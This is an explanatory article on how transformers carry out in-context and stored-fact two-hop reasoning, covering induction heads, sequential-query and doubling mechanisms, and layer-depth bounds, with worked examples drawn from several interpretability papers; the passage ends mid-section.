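# Mechanisms of multi-hop reasoning in transformers and how they emerge in training

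## The two-hop task and the parts of a transformer that matter for it

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by combining several facts, each of which supplies the item that the next one starts from. The smallest case has two hops. For example, if Anna's manager is Ben, and Ben works in Oslo, then Anna's manager works in Oslo. If a language model answers where Anna's manager works without first writing Ben's name, any intermediate step takes place inside the network, and researchers have to look for it there. Two-hop questions are a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, because experimenters know in advance which intermediate item a correct derivation needs. These networks are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models.

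### The task

A hop is one lookup that leads from an entity to another entity through a stated or stored fact. In a chain A→B, B→C, the source entity is A, the bridge entity is B, and the end entity, which is also the answer, is C. One small prompt can carry most of the discussion:

A→B, D→E, B→C, E→F; A?

The right answer is C. The premises D→E and E→F form a distractor chain, which is complete but has nothing to do with the question. Most of this vocabulary comes from *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which also calls the entity before an arrow the parent and the entity after it the child. B is therefore a child in its first appearance and a parent in its second.

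The distractor chain means a model needs the query to answer reliably. In the shorter prompt "A→B, B→C; A?", C is the only entity that appears after an arrow and never before one, so a model could pick it out without using the query. With the distractor chain, both C and F fit that description, and a model that ignores the query will be right about half the time.

This is an in-context two-hop task, since both premises are in the prompt. Experimenters can reassign the letters for every prompt, as Guo and colleagues did, so that the link between A and B exists only there. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses a stored-fact two-hop task, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". This prompt gives the source (a song) and two relations (singer, mother), but neither fact. The model has to recall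 both facts from its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. It must recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder, and then who his mother is. Each of these is an atomic fact, a triple of entity, relation and entity.

The two tasks have the same structure, but a result about one may not hold for the other. When the premises are in the prompt, the difficulty is finding the right ones among the rest. When the task relies on stored facts, the prompt contains no premises to find. The training text may also have mentioned the song and the singer's mother together, so a model could produce the answer without using the bridge. The task with premises in the prompt avoids this confound because its letters are freshly shuffled.

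In either task, a model can also write out the middle step. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this literature, distinguishes implicit (or latent) reasoning, which stays within the network's internal activations, from explicit reasoning, which the model puts into words as a "chain of thought". Once the model has written "B", B is part of its input and only a one-hop question remains. A model that reasons latently has to complete both hops in a single pass through its layers.

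### Tokens, the residual stream and the order of layers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* as a system for machine translation. The language models descended from it keep only the half that predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In the running example every letter is a token. Without arrows and punctuation, which Guo and colleagues also leave out, the prompt becomes a sequence of nine:

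A B D E B C E F A

The network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The embedding alone doesn't encode the token's position, so Vaswani and colleagues added a positional encoding to it, built from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They chose this form because the encoding of a position a fixed distance away is a linear function of the current position's encoding, which should make it easy for the network to learn a rule such as "one place back".

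Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that carries information between layers. A layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, so different layers can use different parts of it. The vector at one position can therefore hold its own token in one part and information copied from other tokens in another part, the buffer. For example, the vector at the second position might contain B as its own token and A in its buffer, which together record that A came just before this B.

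After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In the running example, only the prediction at the ninth position counts, so information that favours C has to reach the vector of the final A there.

A standard layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP applies the same small network to each position separately:

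$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

An MLP can transform the information at a position but cannot bring in information from another position. Only attention can do that, so any solution to the in-context task needs attention to carry C, or something that stands for C, to the end of the prompt. In the stored-fact task, the prompt contains no premises to copy, so the weights have to supply both links. MLPs are an obvious place to look for these links because they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as Elhage and colleagues note. MLPs are also the part those researchers had the least success interpreting.

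The attention heads in a layer all work in parallel on the same input, so a head cannot use the result of another head in its own layer. A computation that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer.

### Attention as a lookup

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $t$ represents what that position is to match, the key at position $j$ what position $j$ offers for matching, and the value what the head will copy if the match succeeds. The weight that position $t$ places on position $j$ is

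$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{tj} v_j$, to the residual stream at position $t$ after one more linear map. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for training. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large scores would push the function into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

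This function, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the final A in the running example scores $u$ against one position and zero against the other eight. With $u = 0$, the matching position receives a weight of 0.11, the same as the others. With $u = 2$ it receives 0.48, and with $u = 5$ it receives 0.95. A head with large scores therefore copies almost entirely from one position, which it selects based on its content rather than its location. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes attention as a content-addressable memory.

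The sum in the formula runs only up to $t$. This restriction is the causal mask: a position may draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. In matrix form, with a row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for each position, it appears as an extra term:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The entries of $M$ are zero for permitted pairs and $-\infty$ for forbidden ones, which makes the attention weights for the forbidden pairs exactly zero. In the running example, the B at position 2 can receive information from the first A but not from C, which comes four positions later. The query comes last, so it can receive information from the whole prompt.

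### An induction head finds B

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It completes the pattern "A B … A" with B, whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only transformers but not in one-layer ones, and explained why the mechanism needs the second layer.

A head in the first layer uses the positional encoding to attend one place back, and it copies the token it finds there into the buffer of the current position. After that layer the running example looks like this:

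| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | D | E | B | C | E | F | A |
| Buffer | – | A | B | D | E | B | C | E | F |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 9, it forms its query from that position's own token, A, and its keys from the buffers. Only the buffer at position 2 contains A, so nearly all the attention weight goes there, and the head copies that position's own token, B, to the end of the prompt. This raises the logit of B, and the model predicts B.

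B is the correct answer to "what came after A?", but the two-hop question asks for C. The buffer at C's position, 6, holds B, and a query made from A doesn't match there because A and C are never adjacent. A second induction head in the same layer would make the same match and return B again. To reach C, either an earlier layer must already have carried A into C's buffer, or the head must search with B instead of A. B is available at position 9 only after the first lookup has finished, so the search with B must happen in a later layer. The core of the sequential query mechanism is two successive searches, the second using the result of the first.

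The table also shows that two buffers contain B, one at position 6, where C is the child of B, and one at position 3, where D just happens to follow B. A search for B would therefore return a mixture of C and D. The first-layer head can avoid this by copying only from parent to child within each pair. It can do so from position alone, because the children are all at even positions.

Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys, as in the induction head, and Q-composition when it enters the later head's query, as in the search for B.

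Such a circuit is hard to trace through the weights of a large model, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. The researchers fed a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot merely be reproducing word pairs common in the training text.

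### What attention maps, lenses and interventions can prove

An attention map displays the weights $a_{tj}$ as a grid. For the induction head above, the row for position 9 would show one bright cell, at position 2. Inferring a mechanism from such a map can be misleading. When nothing matches, heads often place their weight on a default token whose value vector is small, so a head can transfer almost no information even where the map shows a bright cell. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the map of an induction head doesn't show the first-layer head it depends on.

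The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens that score highest. If B scores highly at position 9 after the second layer, this suggests that the bridge has arrived there, but not that any later layer uses it. Failing to find B is also only weak evidence that it is absent. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They also found that its results are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the same feature can be represented differently in different layers.

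Attention maps and the logit lens provide only correlational evidence, because they observe a running model without changing it. To test causal claims, researchers have to intervene on the model. In an ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and measure how much performance falls. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all induction heads in language models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and one with 3 billion stayed somewhat above it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This control is important because almost any large enough damage will hurt a network. An ablation can also miss a head that matters if another head does the same job. When accuracy does fall, the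 ablation shows that the component was needed, but not what information it carried.

Activation patching can show what information an internal vector carries. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and inserts a vector from one run (the donor) at the same place in the other (the recipient). Suppose the recipient is the running example and the donor is "G→E, A→B, E→H, B→C; G?", whose answer is H. If a second-layer head delivers the bridge to the final position, as is thought, its output in the donor run should represent E. Inserting that output into the running example, where E leads to F, should then change the answer from C to F. An answer of H would mean that the head had already delivered the end entity, and an answer of C would mean that its output does not determine the answer. Since G does not occur in the running example, an answer of F is unlikely to come from a leftover trace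 of the donor's source. Each test covers only one head on one pair of prompts, so a general claim needs many tests.

Olsson and colleagues used ablations on small attention-only models and called the resulting evidence strong and causal. For large models, they claimed only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they warned that it could be confounded.

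### Plateaus, phase transitions and grokking

The remaining terms describe how a skill appears in training. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. In the running example, a model that split its probability evenly between C and F would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. A phase transition is a sharp change in loss or accuracy over few training steps after a plateau.

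The formation of induction heads is a well-documented relative of this pattern. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and tracked how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a rough measure of how much it gained from context. In every model with more than one layer, most of that gain arrived in a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. (Olsson and colleagues write "phase change".)

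Grokking is generalisation to unseen cases that comes long after a model has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) coined the term in *Grokking*, where they trained a two-layer transformer on tables of arithmetic operations with some of the entries left out. In their best-known run, the model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within a thousand steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

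So a phase transition is a steep change in one curve, while grokking is a delay between two curves, accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on the rest. Either can occur without the other. In the run just described, the climb came late, but it took most of a million steps, so it was hardly sudden when counted in steps. Grokking also requires a fixed set of examples that the model can memorise. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the training data are fresh at every step, so the model has nothing to memorise, and the abrupt drops in loss are not grokking. The same holds for in-context prompts with newly shuffled letters. Grokking is possible with stored facts because they form a fixed list. These terms are used more loosely in the literature. Pan and colleagues, for example, count grokking as a kind of phase transition.

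## What a three-layer transformer learns on two-hop prompts

Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on the in-context two-hop task and studied what each layer does. They found that the network learns two solutions in succession. Early in training, it uses a random guessing mechanism, which picks out the end entities in the prompt and divides probability evenly among them, regardless of the question. Several hundred steps later, it begins to answer correctly using a sequential query mechanism, in which the final token retrieves the bridge in one layer and uses it to retrieve the end entity in the next.

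### The network and its prompts

Each training prompt contains five chains, unlike the running example, which has two. One chain answers the question and the other four are distractors. The ten premises are shuffled, except that the first premise of a chain always comes before the second. Each premise takes two tokens and the query takes one, which makes 21. The full sequence has 23 tokens, so the other two are presumably a start marker and the answer at the end.

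The vocabulary has 30 entities, and Guo and colleagues reassigned them for every prompt. If the fifteen entities in a prompt are all different, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to assign them. The network trained on 512 new prompts at each of 10,000 steps, about five million in all, so it could not have memorised the possible prompts.

The network has three layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. Using one head per layer makes the analysis much easier because only attention moves information between positions, so three attention maps show every route that information can take through the network. In a language model with dozens of heads per layer, information can take many routes at once, and several heads may perform the same function.

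The wide residual stream also helps. Giving each of the 30 entities its own direction takes 30 dimensions. The solution described below needs four such sets, one for a position's own token, one for each of two buffers, and one for the output. Adding a direction for each of the 23 positions brings the total to 143, well below the stream's width of 256. The network therefore doesn't have to store several kinds of information in overlapping directions, as models with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens must. This choice of sizes probably explains some of the tidiness of the results.

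Guo and colleagues also ablated the MLPs and concluded that their analysis could leave them out. This is plausible for the in-context task but would be a poor assumption for stored facts.

### Two stages of training

The loss fell slowly over roughly the first 400 steps, dropped abruptly at around step 800, and was close to zero by the end of training. Guo and colleagues report consistent results across random seeds.

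To see what a given loss would mean here, it helps to calculate the loss of a network that has narrowed the answer down to a certain set and divides its probability evenly over that set:

| Candidates | Number | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entities in the vocabulary | 30 | 3% | 3.40 |
| Entities in the prompt | 15 | 7% | 2.71 |
| Entities that appear as a child | 10 | 10% | 2.30 |
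| Entities that appear as a child and never as a parent | 5 | 20% | 1.61 |
| The end entity of the query's chain | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The first four rows don't depend on the query. If every chain is equally likely to be the one queried, no method that ignores the query can achieve a loss below 1.61. A network can reach that loss in small steps, because each narrowing of the candidates lowers the loss by itself. To lower it further, the network must link the query to one particular end entity, which requires two premises.

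The network had trained on about 200,000 prompts by step 400 and about 400,000 by step 800. More than nine tenths of the training came after the jump. Guo and colleagues show complete attention maps for step 400, when the network was guessing, and step 10,000, long after it began answering correctly.

### The random guessing mechanism

In the running example, A B D E B C E F A, the parents are at the odd positions before the query and the children are at the even ones. To guess well, the network has to score C and F, which appear only as children, above B and E, which are children in one premise and parents in another.

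One attention head can't do this alone. If it attended only to the children, B, E, C and F would get equal scores. It also can't subtract the parents, because attention weights are never negative and a head applies the same linear map at every position. If copying B from position 2 raises B's score, copying it from position 5 does too.

The network gets around this by splitting the computation across two layers. At step 400, each child in the second layer attends equally to all the parents before it and stores a mixture of them in its buffer. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the children. Each child's own token raises that token's score, and the parents in its buffer lower theirs. These two contributions cancel for the bridges, while the end entities receive only the positive one.

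The arithmetic for the running example is short. In the second layer, the child at position 2 has only one parent before it, so its buffer contains A at full weight. The child at position 4 stores A and D at one half each, C at position 6 stores A, D and B at one third each, and F at position 8 stores all four parents at one quarter each. The query then averages over the four children:

| Entity | A | B | C | D | E | F |
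|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received as a child | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Received as a parent | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Score if parents count against, four times as strongly | −2.08 | −0.33 | 0.25 | −1.08 | 0 | 0.25 |

The factor of four is illustrative, and the trained weights may not match it exactly. C and F get equal scores for any factor, because each is a child once and never a parent. If the output matrix multiplies these scores by 20, C and F each receive a probability of just under 50%, and everything else together receives less than 1%. The loss is then about 0.70, very close to the ln 2 loss from guessing evenly between C and F.

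In the table, the mechanism is weakest for E, which appears as a parent only in the last premise. Only F therefore has E in its buffer, where it shares space with three other parents. B appears as a parent earlier, and the network suppresses it more easily. The imbalance grows with five chains. A bridge that is a parent only in the last premise then reaches the query with a weight of 0.01 as a parent and 0.1 as a child, so the negative contribution has to be ten times as strong to cancel the positive one.

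This calculation doesn't use the identity of the query. If the last token were D instead of A, the query would still average over the same four children and give C and F the same scores, although the right answer would now be F. "Random" is a slightly misleading name for this behavior, because the network always produces the same, nearly even distribution over the end entities for a given prompt.

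### The sequential query mechanism

By step 10,000, each child in the first layer attends to its own parent and copies the parent into its buffer. In the second layer, the query attends to the child whose buffer contains the query's own token. This child is the bridge, and the query copies it into a second buffer. In the third layer, the query uses that copy to attend to the end entity, which it copies to the output.

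In the running example, the vectors contain the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | D | E | B | C | E | F | A |
| First buffer, after layer 1 | – | A | – | D | – | B | – | E | – |
| Second buffer, after layer 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | B |
| Output, after layer 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | C |

A dash marks a place where the mechanism uses nothing, though the trained network may well store something there. The first layer copies only within pairs, so a search for B leads only to C.

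The attention scores show what the network compares in each layer. Let $p_i$ be the positional encoding of position $i$, $e_A$ the embedding of A, and $b^{(1)}_i$ and $b^{(2)}_i$ the contents of the first and second buffers at position $i$. $Q^{(\ell)}$ and $K^{(\ell)}$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys in layer $\ell$. Leaving out the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the three scores that matter are

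$$s^{(1)}_{i,\,i-1} = p_i^\top Q^{(1)\top} K^{(1)} p_{i-1} \quad \text{for even } i$$

$$s^{(2)}_{9,\,2} = e_A^\top\, Q^{(2)\top} K^{(2)}\, b^{(1)}_2$$

$$s^{(3)}_{9,\,6} = b^{(2)\top}_9 Q^{(3)\top} K^{(3)}\, b^{(1)}_6$$

The first-layer score depends only on position, so it is the same for every child-parent pair, whatever the entities are. The second-layer score compares the query's own token with a buffer, as in an ordinary induction head.

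The third layer's attention score compares two buffers. The query side contains the copy of B that the second layer took from position 2, and the key side contains the copy of B that the first layer took from position 5 and stored at position 6. The network joins the two premises by matching these copies. They have passed through the value matrices of different layers, so they need not be similar vectors, and $Q^{(3)}$ and $K^{(3)}$ have to translate one form into the other for all 30 entities. This layer uses both Q-composition and K-composition. It can read the first layer's buffer at position 6 only because the residual stream has carried it unchanged through the second layer.

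Now the answer depends on which token is the query. If D were the last token, the second layer would find D in the buffer at position 4 and fetch E. The third layer would then find E in the buffer at position 8 and fetch F.

Distractor chains do little harm to this mechanism because they only add positions whose buffers don't match. Suppose a lookup must place 95% of its weight on the matching position, and every other position scores zero. With the running example's eight other positions, the match needs a score of 5.0. With five chains and twenty other positions it needs 5.9, and with a hundred chains and four hundred other positions it needs 8.9. The required score grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The first layer is a more likely obstacle for much longer prompts, since it relies on position and this network was trained on only 23 positions.

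### What the attention maps leave open

The attention maps are the main evidence for both mechanisms. At step 10,000, they show the query receiving information from the bridge in the second layer and from the end entity in the third. The network has no other heads, so C must have reached the final position along one of these routes.

Guo and colleagues also examined what the copies contain. For every token, they averaged the value vectors over 512 prompts and passed the average through the final normalisation and the output matrix, as in the logit lens. The resulting probability of the token itself rose quickly in training, so the values carry the identity of the token they come from. The usual objection to the logit lens is weaker for the third layer, because no later attention layer can change what its head adds.

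Guo and colleagues also compared the value vectors with the token embeddings. The similarity was below 1/√256 (about 0.06), the level they expected between two random vectors in 256 dimensions. A buffer needs this separation to keep a position's own token distinct from the copies stored there. The two findings are compatible only if the output matrix differs from the embedding matrix, because a vector with so little similarity to the embedding of B could hardly raise the score of B through that same embedding.

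Neither measurement shows why the third-layer head selects C instead of F. On the proposed account, the query now carries B and matches the B in the buffer at C. But the head could also select C through the double induction head mechanism, in which C collects its own source, A, in the second layer and the query then matches C directly. The attention maps are some evidence against this mechanism, because they show the query attending sharply to the bridge in the second layer, which the mechanism doesn't require. They don't rule it out, because the network could fetch B without using it.

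Activation patching could distinguish the two candidate mechanisms. If an experimenter made the second-layer head deliver E instead of B, a third layer that searches with the bridge would answer F instead of C. The first version of the paper reports no such experiment. The MLP ablation can't distinguish the mechanisms, because both consist entirely of attention. Guo and colleagues also offer a three-parameter model of training in support of their causal claims, but they built only the sequential query mechanism into it, so it can't show which mechanism the full network uses.

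The case for the random guessing mechanism also has a weakness, because Guo and colleagues describe the first layer in two different ways. In the main text, they say it copies each parent to its child in both stages of training. In the appendix, when discussing the maps for step 400, they say each token in that layer attends uniformly to all the tokens before it. The guess works much the same way under either description, since the second layer gathers the parents and can tell them from the children by position.

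The first layer's behavior at step 400 matters considerably, however, for explaining the jump at step 800. If the layer was already copying parents at step 400, the network had the information for both lookups several hundred steps before it could use it, and only the second and third layers still had to change. If attention there was still uniform, all three layers had to change at about the same time. The appendix is probably more reliable, because it describes the attention map at step 400 specifically.

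### Premises in a fixed order

The prompts always give the first premise of a chain before the second, so a child's position helps predict its role. The child in the first premise of a prompt can only be a bridge, and the child in the last premise can only be an end entity. If every permitted order is equally likely, the child in premise number $s$ out of ten is an end entity with probability $(s-1)/9$, which is 4/9 for the fifth premise. A network could improve its guesses a little by favouring late children, without comparing children and parents. Position doesn't reveal which end entity belongs to the query, though, so it can't explain the near-perfect answers after the jump.

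The fixed order also keeps the double induction head mechanism available. C always comes after A→B, so the causal mask allows C to collect A. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) sets up the task differently. Its "retrieval problem" extends the induction head pattern to a chain of $D$ lookups and lists the links in reverse order. With two lookups and no distractor chain, such a prompt is B C A B A.

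The sequential query mechanism gives the right answer on this prompt. After the first layer, C at position 2 has B in its buffer, and B at position 4 has A. The query at position 5 finds A in the buffer at position 4 and fetches B, then finds B in the buffer at position 2 and fetches C. The double induction head mechanism fails because C comes before A and can't receive information from it. A network trained on reversed prompts could use a different shortcut, in which B at position 4 fetches C from position 2, as in an ordinary induction head, and the query then fetches C from position 4 in a single lookup.

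Guo and colleagues' network had no opportunity to learn that shortcut, because the child B always came before C in its training prompts. Reversed prompts would therefore be an easy way to test the trained network. Correct answers would be good evidence for the sequential query mechanism, even without any intervention on the network's internal vectors. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network never saw that order in training.

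## How many layers a chain of lookups needs

The sequential query mechanism uses one layer to copy parents to their children and one more layer for each hop, so a question with k hops needs k+1 layers, and sixteen hops need seventeen. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that a transformer can manage with far fewer. It processes all positions in a prompt at the same time, so it can assemble different stretches of the chain in parallel, and the number of layers then grows only with the logarithm of k. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Trained networks have turned out to use both kinds of solution.

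### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues generalised the task of an induction head. One hop goes from the current token to its most recent earlier occurrence and then one place forward. For a sequence $X$, a hop from position $i$ leads to position

$$\mathrm{find}(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}$$

The k-hop task applies this step k times, and the answer is the token at the last position reached. If any search finds no match, the answer is a null symbol. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the final a leads to the b at position 7, because the previous a is at position 6. That b leads to the c at position 5, because the previous b is at position 4. The one-hop answer is b and the two-hop answer is c. The network has to answer at every position, not only the last.

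Each hop moves to an earlier position in the prompt, so the task suits prompts that list the links in reverse order. In the running example, A B D E B C E F A, the first hop goes from the final A to the B at position 2, and the search stops there because there is no earlier B. In the reversed prompt B C A B A, two hops from the final A lead to C.

### Doubling

A four-hop chain shows how the construction saves layers. Take the links P→Q, Q→R, R→S and S→T, listed in reverse and followed by the query P:

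S T R S Q R P Q P

The table tracks the five positions that matter. An entry such as "R (6)" means that the position stores the token R and R's own position, 6.

| Position | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | T | S | R | Q | P |
| Layer 1: previous token | S | R | Q | P | Q |
| Layer 2: one hop | – | T (2) | S (4) | R (6) | Q (8) |
| Layer 3: two hops | – | – | T (2) | S (4) | R (6) |
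| Layer 4: four hops | – | – | – | – | T (2) |

The first two layers form an induction head at every position, which gives each position its one-hop result. In the third layer, each position attends to the position it has stored and copies the result there. The query attends to position 8 and copies that position's one-hop result, R, which is two hops from the query. In the fourth layer, the query attends to position 6 and copies its two-hop result, T, which is four hops from the query. Each further layer doubles the number of hops.

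Sanford and colleagues give the depth for a chain of k lookups as $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. One head per layer is enough, and the embedding dimension doesn't have to grow with k or with the length of the prompt. They let the network compute any function at each position, so the result measures only how much communication between positions the task needs.

When k is a power of two, the formula follows from the doubling. For other values, the printed proof appears to be one layer short. Its pointers reach at most $2^{L-2}$ hops after $L$ layers, so four layers cover only four hops, but the formula also gives four layers for five, six or seven hops. Adding a layer fixes this, and the number of layers still grows logarithmically with k.

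### The double induction head mechanism

Guo and colleagues' prompts list the links forwards, so the bridge at position 2 can't look ahead to C. The same trick works from the other end of the chain, where C collects its own source. Guo and colleagues call the two-hop version of Sanford and colleagues' construction the double induction head mechanism. On the running example it runs as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
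|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | D | E | B | C | E | F | A |
| First buffer, after layer 1 | – | A | – | D | – | B | – | E | – |
| Second buffer, after layer 2 | – | – | – | – | – | A | – | D | – |
| Output, after layer 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | C |

The first layer copies each parent to its child, as in sequential querying. In the second layer, position 6 uses the B in its buffer to search for a position whose own token is B. Positions 2 and 5 match, but only position 2 has something in its first buffer, so the head copies A from that buffer to C's position. The head copies D from position 4 to F's position in the same way. In the third layer, the query searches the second buffers for A, finds it at position 6, and copies C to the output.

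The query never retrieves B, because the joining has already happened at C before the query attends to it. This mechanism would appear in an attention map as C attending to position 2 in the second layer.

The number of layers separates them only for longer chains:

| Hops, k | Doubling, log₂ k + 2 | Sequential querying, k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 17 |

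Guo and colleagues call the double induction head mechanism theoretically optimal in depth, but they observe that their network tends to learn sequential querying "even for the simplest two-hop reasoning". At two hops, both mechanisms take three layers, so something other than depth, perhaps the network's initial weights, must have determined which one it learned. A fairer test would be a five-layer network on four hops, where sequential querying needs all five layers and the double induction head mechanism needs only four.

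### Why fewer layers are probably not enough

Sanford and colleagues also give a reason to think that the number of layers must grow at least logarithmically with k if the network is narrow. They compare transformers with Massively Parallel Computation, a theoretical model of computer clusters. In each round, many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, compute locally and then exchange messages. They proved that such a cluster can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. A very shallow transformer for the k-hop task would therefore give a cluster algorithm that needs very few rounds.

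The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture rules out such an algorithm. According to the conjecture, a cluster of this kind needs at least about log n rounds to distinguish a graph that is a single ring of n nodes from one that is two separate rings of n/2 nodes each.

Sanford and colleagues turn this puzzle into a k-hop question. They write each edge of a k-node graph as a pattern of nine tokens in which two hops lead from one end of the edge to the other. They then repeat the list of edges k/2 times so that the next edge always appears further back. Starting from node 1, k hops cross k/2 edges. The walk ends back at node 1 if there are two rings, but only halfway around if there is one.

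Nobody has proved the conjecture, though Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, describe it as widely believed and note that other results in the field already depend on it. The bound applies only when k grows as a fixed power of the prompt's length, up to the square root, and the embedding dimension multiplied by the number of heads stays well below k. A network whose embedding is as wide as the prompt is long could gather the whole prompt at one position, where an MLP could do the remaining computation. Guo and colleagues' network has 256 dimensions for 23 tokens, which is well outside the bound's range. The bound also describes only growth rates, so it can't settle whether two hops need exactly three layers.

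Sanford and colleagues also prove bounds for some other architectures without relying on a conjecture. A recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, needs either k layers or a width of at least the order of $N/k^6$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens. Several substitutes for attention that take less compute have a similar limitation, but one that Liu and colleagues built on approximate nearest-neighbour search solves the k-hop task in nearly the optimal number of layers.

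### Networks that learned to double

Sanford and colleagues then tested what small GPT-2-style transformers learn in training. Each input consisted of a number k from 0 to 16 and a string of 99 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with no letter twice in a row. The transformers had four heads per layer and 128 dimensions, and they trained for 100,000 steps with 32 new sequences per step.

| Layers | Parameters | Hops solved with small error | Reach of sequential querying |
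|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 million | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.61 million | up to 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.81 million | up to 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.01 million | up to 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.21 million | up to 16, the most tested | 5 |

Each network's error rose steeply past a certain number of hops. The three-layer network had an error of at most 1% on one and two hops, but much more after that. The two-layer network had an error of at least 10% on everything beyond one hop. The four-layer network got 61% of the tokens wrong on sixteen hops, where guessing evenly among four letters would get 75% wrong. Each added layer doubled the range, as the construction predicts, and the five- and six-layer networks handled far more hops than one per layer.

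Doubling both the number of heads and the embedding dimension improved a network about as much as adding one layer, but required more parameters. A wide five-layer network has 4.0 million parameters, compared with 1.2 million for a narrow six-layer one.

The attention maps also resembled the construction. For one input with sixteen hops, Sanford and colleagues compared where heads in the six-layer network attended with the positions that one hop, two hops and so on would reach. In the first layer, a head attended to the previous token. In layers 2 to 6, heads attended to the positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, while in the proof's construction they would attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. Averages over ten inputs gave similar results. When the four-layer network failed at sixteen hops, its deeper heads matched none of the hop positions strongly.

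This evidence is correlational, since Sanford and colleagues report no ablation or patching of these heads. They call the single-input comparison inconclusive and note that the task is easier than it looks, because the embedding has more dimensions than the sequence has tokens, and with only four letters the previous occurrence is usually close. By a rough calculation, a hop goes back three positions on average, so sixteen hops cover about half the sequence. Still, the deepest networks must use some form of shortcut, because six layers can't perform sixteen lookups one after another.

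Sanford and colleagues trained their network to answer at every position and for every number of hops up to sixteen, which probably favoured doubling. A two-hop result in the middle of the sequence was therefore a correct answer as well as a building block for the four-hop result. Guo and colleagues trained their network to give only one answer, at the query, so nothing directly rewarded it for collecting A at C.

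### Climbing a tree one edge per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found both strategies in one network. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then names a leaf as the goal and the root as the start. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. At every fork, it must work out in a single forward pass which child leads to the goal.

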